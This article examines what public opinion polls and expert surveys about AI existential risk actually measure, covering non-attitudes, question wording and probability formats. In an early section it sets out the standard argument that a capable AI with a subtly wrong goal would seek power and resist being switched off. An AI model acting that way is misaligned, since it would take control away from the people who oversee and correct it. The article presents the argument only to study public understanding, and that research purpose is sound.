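# Measuring public beliefs about AI existential risk, and whether they reflect understanding

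## What a survey answer about AI catastrophe can measure

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Specialists have argued about this risk for years, and pollsters now ask the general public about it and find widespread concern. Working out what the public's answers are evidence of is a separate task, which draws on survey methodology, the psychology of risk and the testing of science knowledge.

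An interviewer asks a respondent how concerned she is that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and she picks "very concerned", as 38 percent of American adults did in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A respondent who says she is worried about an AI catastrophe may have followed an argument about advanced AI and found it convincing. She may belong to a party, church or profession whose members mostly worry about AI, and her answer may keep her in agreement with them (psychologists call this kind of reasoning identity-protective cognition). She may dislike AI, perhaps because of what it has done to her job or her children's homework. A general good or bad feeling that influences answers to specific questions is called affective orientation. She may trust someone who is worried, such as a well-known scientist, and have adopted the conclusion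 without learning the reasons. Or she may never have thought about the matter until the interviewer raised it and made up an answer on the spot, which survey researchers call a non-attitude.

Several of these can be true of her at once, and not all of them are failings. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer believe it on trust, which is sensible.

### The argument, and why people reject it

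Whether she understands the argument depends on what there is to understand. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, including planning, research and persuasion, and they may succeed.
2. Engineers do not write such a system's goals down line by line. Training shapes them, and nobody can yet check reliably what the system will pursue in a situation it has not met before.
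3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to gather power and avoid being switched off, without any malice.
4. If that system is better than people at getting its way, people could lose control for good, or die.

Critics dispute different parts of this argument. Some expect progress to stall before such systems are built, or to be slow enough for society to adapt. Some think that training already produces acceptable behaviour and that ordinary testing will catch failures while they are small. Others deny that AI systems have goals in the sense step 3 requires, or doubt that intelligence alone could overcome armies, laws and off switches. Others accept that each step is possible but think the whole chain is so unlikely that AI's present harms deserve attention first.

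### Five questions that sound alike

Polls and headlines often run together several things that a careful questionnaire would keep apart. An invented sample question for each makes the differences plainer:

- Belief (is it true?): "Could AI cause human extinction? Yes, no, or don't know."
- Probability (how likely is it?): "What is the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that AI causes human extinction by 2100?"
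- Worry: "How concerned are you that AI could threaten human survival?"
- Policy priority: "Which of these ten problems should the government deal with first?"
- Comprehension: "According to people who warn of AI catastrophe, why might an AI system resist being switched off?"

A person can answer "yes" to the first and "1 percent" to the second, and still worry a great deal because so much is at stake. Another might say "30 percent" and hardly worry because they think nothing can be done. Worrying about AI also doesn't always mean wanting to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 American adults. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted AI stopped completely, and most thought the country needed AI to compete.

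Comprehension differs most from the rest because it does not depend on agreement. An engineer who can explain all four steps of the argument but rejects the second, because she thinks training gives her enough control, understands the argument and disagrees with it. A man who answers "yes, extinction" because he expects robots to start hating their makers agrees with the conclusion, but for a reason that is not part of the argument.

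Older research on other subjects suggests that the second case is not unusual. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of survey research on people without real opinions, cites a national Gallup sample in which 96 percent had a view on how important a balanced budget was. In the same sample, 25 percent did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time, and another 8 percent wrongly thought it was. At least 29 percent therefore had a view on the importance of a balanced budget without knowing whether the budget was balanced. Those who called a balanced budget very important were also less likely to know that the budget was out of balance than those who thought it unimportant (65 percent compared with 85 percent).

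Smith warns against reading too much into gaps like these. A free-market conservative who opposes minimum wages on principle can sincerely oppose raising the minimum wage without knowing what it is. Similarly, someone who distrusts powerful technology in general could give a sincere answer about AI without knowing any of the four steps, though the answer would mostly reflect her opinion of technology.

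### Answers from people with no opinion

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse. He analysed a study in which interviewers asked the same American voters the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers given two years apart were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same position relative to the others.

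Smith explains why Converse did not interpret this as people changing their minds. The overall percentages hardly moved, so people switching in one direction would have had to cancel out those switching in the other almost exactly. Answers four years apart were also typically as closely related as answers two years apart, but if opinions had really been drifting, they should have drifted further over four years.

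Converse proposed instead that the public fell into two groups, people with fixed opinions and people who answered at random. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, 20 people in 100 hold a real opinion and 80 answer at random (80 percent is about the most extreme estimate that Smith reports). At the second interview, on average, 40 of those 80 will repeat their first answer by chance, so 60 people will look consistent though only 20 have an opinion. After a third interview, 40 people will have given the same answer every time, and 20 of them will have answered at random.

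The model also predicts that, among people who switched sides between the first two interviews, answers in the second and third interviews should be uncorrelated. When Converse checked this, the model matched the data almost perfectly on one question, whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. On the other questions it came close, leaving some room for genuine changes of mind.

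Other researchers were not persuaded. Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews and attributed most of the error to the questions, which he thought were too imprecise to capture opinions that people did hold. Robert Erikson's reanalysis also rejected the literal version of the two-group model. Smith takes a middle view, in which hidden non-attitudes are common but shade gradually into weak opinions and then firm ones.

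Asking about laws that do not exist avoids the dispute, since nobody can have a prior opinion about them. George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a made-up Public Affairs Act, and 33 percent took sides. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure bills, and 26 to 31 percent gave opinions. The share depends heavily on whether the survey gives people an easy way to avoid giving an opinion. When Bishop's team added the option "haven't thought much about this issue", the proportion with an opinion fell from 24 to 4 percent in one experiment, according to HuffPost.

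Many respondents based their answers on what a bill's name seemed to mean, which is evidence against Converse's view that such answers are random. One of the obscure bills was the Monetary Control Act, which dealt with bank regulation. People who wanted inflation under control assumed that the act would help and said they supported it.

Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found the same habit in Britain, where 15 percent of a sample supported or opposed a non-existent Monetary Control Bill and 11 percent did so for a non-existent Agricultural Trade Bill. Those figures are lower than the American ones, probably because respondents could choose "neither support nor oppose". Labour voters were more likely than others to favour the agricultural bill, perhaps because they thought it was about aid to poor countries. People who called themselves interested in politics were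 the most likely to give an opinion. Respondents who did well on a three-question political quiz were less likely to give one, although that result was statistically clear for only one of the two bills.

Mentioning a party leader can also lead people to give an opinion they didn't have before. HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov asked about the invented Public Affairs Act again in an online poll, with "unsure" as an option, and 15 percent gave an opinion on repealing it. They told a separate group that President Obama wanted to repeal it, and 39 percent of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3 percent of Democrats. When they attributed the proposal to Republicans in Congress, 28 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans disagreed. In a table of results, these answers would look like settled group identity, but people formed them during the survey. The problem also occurs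 with real laws. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* describes experiments in which simple changes of wording greatly altered the opinions people reported on the USA Patriot Act, which the public knew little about.

AI is real and people have heard of it, so none of these percentages carries over to it, but the mechanism may well. Respondents who have never considered the matter can form an answer from the words "threaten human survival" in the question, and "very concerned" is a natural response to such a threat.

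### From one answer to a measurement

Understanding, worry and group loyalty are latent variables, which researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from answers to several items (survey or test questions together with their answer options). Construct validity is the degree to which an item or scale measures what its designers want it to measure. On its own, the answer "very concerned" has little construct validity as a measure of understanding, because it fits all five explanations equally well. The explanations differ in what else they predict about the respondent.

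| If her answer reflects | Then researchers should also find that |
|---|---|
| Grasp of the argument | she can restate its steps, and worries less if she comes to doubt one of them |
| Group identity | her answer matches that of her group, and moves when she learns where its leaders stand |
| Affective orientation | she is about as gloomy on AI in medicine, art and schools |
| Trust in a source | she can say whom she relies on, and changes her answer if that person does |
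| A non-attitude | she answers differently a month later, or takes a "haven't thought about it" option |

The meaning of a survey item therefore depends on how answers to it relate to answers on other items, to behaviour (such as giving money, writing to a politician or changing plans) and to performance on a test. Better wording may reduce the noise in a single question, but it can't show how the answers relate to these other measures.

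Reliability is a more modest property. It concerns how strongly the items of a scale hang together, and the usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, with about 0.70 as the customary minimum. For *k* items with equal variances and an average correlation *r* between them,

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

Four items need an average correlation of 0.37 to reach 0.70, but ten need only 0.19, so a long questionnaire can pass even if its questions are only weakly related.

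A worse difficulty is that alpha does not show what the items have in common. Answers to ten questions about AI disaster might correlate because respondents understand the subject, or because people who dislike AI give the gloomy answer ten times. Asking again a month later does not distinguish between these explanations, since a dislike of AI can last as long as an understanding of it. Smith makes a similar point about the fictitious laws, noting that answers people build from a general outlook can correlate with their other answers and would presumably show some consistency over time. It helps to include an item on which dislike and understanding lead to different answers. The sample question about switching a system off could be one, if the options included "because it would come to hate people" and "because it could not finish its task once it was off". The first option is more frightening,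 but it misstates the argument.

For many subjects, researchers can also check beliefs against the facts. Climate change is politically divisive, but it has a large body of established findings. *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* argues that people's stated beliefs about climate change serve two purposes, understanding what science knows and belonging to a community, and that a well-designed test can measure the understanding separately. On such tests, people from different cultural groups disagreed little about what science knows.

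Nobody can yet mark answers to the belief question or the probability question right or wrong, because specialists disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is and the outcome is unknown. Waiting may not help, since someone who put the chance at 10 percent would not be proved wrong if the catastrophe never came. The questions on worry and priority have no correct answers.

An examiner can check whether a respondent describes the argument for AI catastrophe accurately, because the people who warn of catastrophe and their critics have both written down what they think and why. A respondent who thinks the argument depends on machines becoming conscious has misunderstood it, however dangerous AI turns out to be. A worried respondent who thinks the critics' whole case is that computers only do what their programmers tell them has also misunderstood the critics.

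## What opinion polls ask and what they report

In 2023 the share of Americans who seemed to take the idea of extinction by AI seriously was 4 percent, 46 percent or 76 percent, depending on the question. Pollsters use five main kinds of question. They ask how concerned people are about extinction by AI, how likely they think it is, whether they agree with a statement about it, or which cause of extinction on a list is most likely. A few pollsters give no list and ask which causes come to mind. None of these questions tests whether respondents understand the argument that AI could cause extinction, and some make it easier than others to guess or to take hints from the questionnaire.

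### Concern

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September 2026, the university's pollsters, working with its schools of computing and business, asked American adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned, 14 percent not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all. The 73 percent in the poll's headline combines the first two groups.

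Answers to another question in the same poll suggest that these people had at least two different dangers in mind. Asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents (systems that act without step-by-step instructions) doing the harm, 12 percent had no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that they expected no harm. The words "threaten human survival" cover both dangers. A terrorist group that got a chatbot's help with a virus could threaten human survival even if the chatbot did exactly what the group asked, whereas in the four-step argument for AI catastrophe, the danger comes from a system whose goals its makers got wrong.

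Even if everyone in the 33 percent who named autonomous AI as the greater danger was also in the 73 percent concerned about human survival, another 40 percent of adults, more than half of the concerned group, were concerned but did not name it. Someone who worries more about misuse may also worry about autonomous AI, however, and "harm to humanity" can mean much less than extinction. Neither figure therefore measures how many people fear that AI will escape human control.

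In the CBS News poll, which didn't make people choose between autonomous AI and misuse, a majority said autonomous AI worried them. When a poll twelve days later did make them choose, only a third put autonomous AI first.

The two polls also found different levels of support for stopping AI, but they described stopping differently. Very few of CBS's respondents wanted to stop it completely, while 30 percent of Quinnipiac's wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety (another 47 percent wanted them to slow down). Quinnipiac's option is easier to choose because it is temporary and applies only to powerful systems.

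Quinnipiac's respondents viewed AI negatively in general. Fifty-three percent expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of the concern about human survival may come from this general dislike of AI.

YouGov has used a blunter concern question for longer. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. People complained on social media and in the press about the lead-up to this question, which included an item mentioning technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity".

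A few days later YouGov ran the poll again with 1,000 adult citizens. It placed the problematic item after the concern question and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10 percent did, and asked only the others how concerned they were. The result was almost the same, with 18 percent very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned.

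The word "concerned" is still ambiguous, even though the stability suggests that the order of the questions had little effect on the answers. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) noted that a respondent might be reporting how probable she thinks extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious she feels about it. Their think tank, Rethink Priorities, paid for the poll, which surveyed 2,444 American adults that same April. They asked how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society, and estimated that 72 percent worried only a little or not at all. Many people who tell a pollster that they are concerned about AI causing human extinction may therefore seldom think about it otherwise.

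Some respondents say they are concerned about any disaster on a list. In YouGov's second poll, 25 percent were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes. Only 43 percent were concerned about human extinction in general, which YouGov asked about before naming any cause, compared with 46 percent for AI and 66 percent for nuclear weapons. These answers would make little sense as estimates of danger, because human extinction in general includes extinction by nuclear weapons. YouGov suspects that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned, which fits the experiments with fictitious laws.

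The 46 percent result nevertheless encouraged people who already cared about the subject. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and lists AI among the world's most pressing problems, wondered in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* whether it could worry less about sounding like science fiction, though it cautioned that this took the results at face value. It also described the 46 percent as "concerned" or "very concerned", but YouGov's milder answer was "somewhat concerned", which 28 percent of respondents chose.

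### Likelihood

When YouGov asked the same people how likely each cause was to wipe out humanity, 44 percent said AI was at least somewhat likely to. That is close to the share who were concerned about AI doing so, but the two figures differed more for other causes. For example, 62 percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about one, perhaps because some believers would not regard it as a bad thing.

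YouGov's question gave no timeframe, so respondents could have had any period in mind. Elsey and Moss asked about specific periods, and estimated that 9 percent of American adults thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years. The most common answer for both periods was "not at all likely".

ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that 33 percent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent), the loss of many jobs (65 percent), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62 percent) and rising inequality (54 percent).

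These answers are some evidence that people who dislike AI don't always choose the gloomiest answer. In the same poll 57 percent called AI bad for society, so at least 24 percent of adults thought it bad without seeing a high risk of extinction. But "high risk" is vague. A person might call a 5 percent chance of extinction high and a 5 percent chance of a hacked computer low. Saying there is a high risk is also a stronger claim than saying there is some risk. In a Politico poll the month before, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a majority saw some risk of extinction.

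### Agreement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, signed by senior figures in the field. That July the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter control of AI, asked American voters about a nearly identical sentence. Seventy percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

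The statement is hard to disagree with. It presupposes the risk, concerns only reducing it, and places AI beside two dangers that people already fear. Respondents did not have to say what they would give up, or which other priority should receive less attention. A voter who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand could sincerely agree.

The institute reported even higher figures for two other claims, with 76 percent of voters believing that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race and 86 percent that it could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. To reject the first claim, a respondent has to think that such a threat will never arise. These results are good evidence that few voters rule out disaster. An advocate who quotes them as evidence that three-quarters of voters expect one is misreading them, because voters were asked only about what AI could do.

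Policy questions can be leading in the same way. When YouGov first polled people about a six-month pause in some AI development, it told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one, and it quoted the leaders' fears. In that poll, 69 percent supported a pause. Elsey and Moss mentioned only "some" technology leaders, added that others disagreed, and estimated support at 51 percent. The gap should not be attributed entirely to wording, because the two polls drew on different groups of online volunteers, and YouGov found much smaller differences when it gave several versions of the question to randomly chosen groups.

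### Choosing or naming a cause

Elsey and Moss also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. An estimated 42 percent picked nuclear war and 4 percent picked AI. AI ranked below climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic. Rethink Priorities is interested in public outreach about AI risk, so it had no obvious reason to want such a low number for AI.

The 4 percent is low partly because each person had only one choice. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous but nuclear war slightly more so will pick nuclear war, and their concern about AI won't be counted. When YouGov (2025) let 1,128 American citizens choose up to three causes from a list, 16 percent included "robots / artificial intelligence" and 55 percent nuclear war. Only 2 percent included an alien invasion, compared with the 25 percent who were concerned about one in 2023. People apparently call some dangers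 concerning but leave them out when they have to choose.

Any list still suggests answers to respondents. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) instead gave 1,452 adults in Great Britain three blank spaces and asked for the things most likely to lead to human extinction "in the next 100 years". A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. They estimated that about 9 percent of British adults would name AI or robots, compared with 58 percent for climate change, 42 percent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37 percent for pandemics.

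A year earlier, 17 percent of Britons in a YouGov survey had chosen AI from a list. Nearly everyone in the open survey filled all three spaces, whereas YouGov's respondents picked about two causes each, so the open survey should have produced higher percentages. It did for climate change (58 percent compared with 38), but a smaller percentage named AI than had chosen it from YouGov's list. Elsey and Moss offer two guesses. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when they see it, or they may think of it but worry that writing it down would look silly. Only the second group would have had a real opinion about AI extinction before seeing the list.

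General surveys of fear give more prominence to AI's everyday effects. Chapman University asks Americans each year what frightens them. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI entered the top ten for the first time in 2026. The fear that AI will harm the political process ranked third, and the fear that it will hurt the economy ranked seventh. Fears about its effects on the environment, work and personal relationships ranked lower in the top 25.

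| What respondents had to do | Who ran the poll | Sample | Date | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, with two of the university's schools | US adults | September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Say whether they worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | CBS News | 2,051 US adults | September 2026 | Most worried |
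| Rate concern that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | YouGov | 20,810 US adults | April 2023 | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rate the likelihood of extinction by AI within 50 years | Elsey and Moss, Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults | April 2023 | 22% moderately likely or more |
| Rate the risk of extinction from the growth of AI | ABC News, *Washington Post*, Ipsos | 2,545 US adults | October 2026 | 33% "high risk" |
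| Agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | AI Policy Institute | US voters | July 2023 | 70% agreed |
| Pick the single likeliest cause of extinction | Elsey and Moss, Rethink Priorities | 2,444 US adults | April 2023 | 4% picked AI |
| Pick up to three likely causes | YouGov | 1,128 US citizens | August 2025 | 16% included AI |
| Write down three likely causes, with no list | Elsey and Moss, Rethink Priorities | 1,452 British adults | July–August 2024 | 9% named AI |

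### Change over time

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question of the same kind of sample more than once. Our World in Data, a site that collects long-run statistics, notes that such series are rare for opinion on AI. YouGov's concern question is one of the few about extinction. The share of American adults who were very or somewhat concerned was 46 percent in April 2023 and 43 percent that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reported 36 percent at the end of 2024, and YouGov (2025) found 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June.

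Over those two years, concern fell by about ten points and then recovered most of the loss. The fall is too large to be sampling error, but the recovery is less certain. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same, the margin for the difference between them is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points, just under the measured rise of 6.

Other concerns about AI also rose between March and June 2025. The share of Americans who were very concerned about deepfakes (convincing fake video and audio) rose from 58 to 63 percent. The shares who were very concerned about dependence on technology, lost creativity and less face-to-face contact also rose by 5 points each, and the share who expected AI's effect on society to be negative rose from 40 to 47 percent. Concern about extinction grew by about as much as these other concerns, as one would expect if people were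 becoming more negative about AI in general. If an argument about extinction had been persuading them, concern about extinction should have grown more than the others.

Opinion did not worsen on every subject, however. The share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025. At the end of 2024, 53 percent of Americans described themselves as cautious about advances in AI, and YouGov (2026) found nearly the same share, 54 percent, in the spring of 2026. By September 2026, concern about extinction had risen well above its 2023 level among liberals but not among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

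YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) tracks British answers to the list question. The share who put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction was 5 percent in 2016, 7 percent in February 2022 and 17 percent in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement had been in the news. Although more Britons now chose AI from the list, they were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime (about one in ten did).

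Comparing polls with different wording can suggest a trend that isn't real. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 9 percent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Elsey and Moss estimated the figure at 48 percent. Optimism surely did not grow fivefold in that time. Elsey and Moss had offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm, and Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people picture something hostile.

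Small changes in a question are easier to miss. In March 2026 YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. The question did not mention AI, and some respondents may have had nuclear weapons in mind. But on a chart, after the 43 percent from June 2025, the result would look like a slight decline in fear of AI.

Part of the difference between YouGov's 46 percent in April 2023 and Quinnipiac's 73 percent in September 2026 may well be a real increase in concern, given what happened among liberals. But YouGov asked about AI that "will cause the end of the human race", while Quinnipiac asked about AI that could potentially threaten human survival, which is a much weaker claim and so easier to be concerned about. Also, 13 percent gave no level of concern in YouGov's poll, compared with about 2 percent in Quinnipiac's. The two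 totals alone don't show how much of the difference is due to each factor.

Quinnipiac asked a different question, whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. The answers hardly changed between its March 2026 poll and its September poll, which followed the public warnings about rogue AI agents.

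## Experiments on how the question is asked

Experiments can separate the effect of a question's wording from differences in date, sample and pollster. Researchers give two versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of one sample, or both versions to the same people, and compare the answers. In the case with the largest effect, changing the question's format cut the public's typical estimate of the chance of extinction by AI from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million.

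### Percentages and odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes. About half were specialists and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The institute also put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The institute's research director discusses the results in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

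When the graduates first answered, in percentages, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 2 percent, between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent. Karger's first thought was that the institute could have surveyed random people on the internet instead of experts.

The institute then surveyed the same graduates again and gave them a list of ten events with known probabilities. A fair coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, and about 1 newborn in 10 million becomes president of the United States. This time the graduates had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

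| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | The first is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The institute changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take four random groups: percentages with and without examples, and odds with and without examples.

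There are reasons to suspect both the percentage format and the examples. Most people answer a percentage question in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is possible but extremely unlikely has to write a decimal, round down to 0% or round up to 1%. The examples may have pulled answers down. When the institute later cut the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger suggests that they may be bad at judging small probabilities, or that they may have been using the number to mean "very low".

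People can give percentages just as loosely. Karger recalls a podcast on which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist. When pressed on whether that meant zero, she said, in Karger's paraphrase, that it was not zero, maybe 15 percent.

The ratio between the two risks changed far less than the estimates themselves. When the graduates answered in percentages, the median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for AI, and when they answered in odds, it was twice the median for AI. So they seem to have had some sense of AI's share of the total danger, but almost no fixed sense of how large that danger is.

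When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. The effect would probably be smaller for them, since many had settled on a number before the tournament and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But even a far smaller effect would matter. If the format lowered the experts' estimate a hundredfold, it would fall from 3 percent to 3 in 10,000.

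### When 50 percent means "I don't know"

When people can write in any number as a probability, their answers cluster at 50. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin traced much of this clustering to the everyday phrase "fifty-fifty", which people often use to mean they have no idea. Researchers then record this uncertainty as a forecast that the event is as likely as not. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found that showing people a scale from 0 to 100 reduced the problem, apparently because it got them thinking in numbers instead of in the phrase.

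When a few people answer "50" because they don't know, they distort the average only slightly for an ordinary event, such as needing a new car within three years, because the real chance may not be far from 50 percent. For a rare disaster, their answers can make up nearly the whole average. Suppose that 85 people in 100 put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and the other 15 have no estimate and write "50". The median is 0.1 percent, but the mean is (85 × 0.1 + 15 × 50) / 100, or about 7.6 percent, and almost all of it comes from those 15 people.

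Real data can look much like this. *Public opinion about existential risk* describes several studies that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction within 50 years ranged from 0.00001 to 1 percent, while the means ranged from 11 to 18 percent. Between 11 and 18 percent of respondents put the chance at 50 percent or more. Some of them surely meant it, but we can't tell how many from the numbers alone. A follow-up question can help, like the one in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, which has asked people who answer 50 percent whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure.

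Offering ranges instead of a blank space also distorts answers. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys opinion on the future of AI, informally polled about 570 Americans for *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Respondents estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button marked with a range. The overall median was 11 percent and the mean 24 percent, but people with buttons gave substantially lower answers. AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "less than 1 percent" and "1–5 percent" made small answers seem more acceptable. When people gave their estimate a second time, those using a slider moved more, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice, and a researcher could easily mistake that for a change of mind. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy,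 and did not check it carefully for errors.

Asking people to choose a range can also hide answers of exactly 50 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer from a Harvard audience before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent range. That range would include both someone who had worked through the arguments and come out near even odds and someone who meant "who knows?" AI researchers who could give any number in answer to a very similar question had a median of 5 percent. The paper lists the use of ranges among the possible reasons for the gap, along with the fact that the audience chose to attend.

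### One statement, several publics

A poll by Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities best shows how one sample can yield several headlines. On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk, they asked 2,407 American adults from Prolific about the statement. Because Prolific's users are not typical Americans, Elsey and Moss modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then used the model to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered.

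Everyone rated the statement twice, once for agreement and once for support, in random order. An estimated 59 percent agreed with it and 58 percent supported it. The other answers differed a little more, with 26 percent disagreeing but only 22 percent opposed, and 12 percent neutral on agreement compared with 18 percent on support. Some people apparently find it easier to say they disagree with a statement than to say they oppose it.

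Elsey and Moss also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They estimated that the mean answer among US adults would be 26 percent and the median 15 percent, but that the most common answer would be about 1 percent and that 13 percent of adults would answer zero. A journalist could truthfully report either that the average American puts the risk at about one in four or that the most common answer is about 1 percent.

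They themselves warn that the average "may give a somewhat misleading impression" and say that reports should show how the answers are spread. They add that people who state a probability may not have a sound grasp of what it implies. They also expect responses to depend heavily on the question's wording and the answer options.

Their own earlier poll supports the warning. In April they offered answers in words instead of numbers, and an estimated 66 percent of adults called extinction by AI "not at all likely". In June about half gave it a chance of 15 percent or more. If both polls measured the same opinion, at least 16 percent of adults would have to believe both that extinction was "not at all likely" and that its chance was 15 percent or more. The April question covered shorter periods, which may explain some of the difference, but this could explain all of it only if respondents expected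 the danger to rise very steeply late in the century.

People can agree with the CAIS statement without thinking the risk is high, and they can reject it without thinking extinction is impossible. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons people gave for disagreeing. Only 23.4 percent rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. Another common reason was that AI was not a threat yet, and many of the people who said so thought other dangers were more pressing. So someone who disagrees may have much the same beliefs about AI as someone who agrees, but judge the priorities differently.

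### Experts and the wording

Wording affects specialists' answers too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Random subsets of the researchers received different versions of many questions, including the one about extinction.

In the general version of the question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, the median was 10 percent.

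Those medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction (deliberate misuse is another), so it can't be more probable than extinction by AI in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual researcher contradicted himself. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

The doubling of the median from 5 to 10 percent also exaggerates the effect of wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can skip from one to the next when only a few of them change their answer. Wording still had a real effect. Across the survey's different questions, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 percent.

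A third version set a limit of 100 years. The median answer was again 5 percent, and the mean, 14.4 percent, was only slightly lower than in the version without a limit, although a limit should have lowered the answers. Researchers may expect nearly all of the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

The time limit mattered much more in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where each forecaster gave estimates for three years. According to a summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar, the AI experts' median for extinction by AI was 0.02 percent by 2030, 1.1 percent by 2050 and 3 percent by 2100. The superforecasters' medians for the same years were 0.0001, 0.03 and 0.38 percent. Anyone who sees the three dates side by side can tell that the probability should be higher for the later ones. The forecasters also had months to think and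 money at stake, so the layout is not the only difference. Still, a pollster who gives a single date shouldn't assume that respondents have taken it into account.

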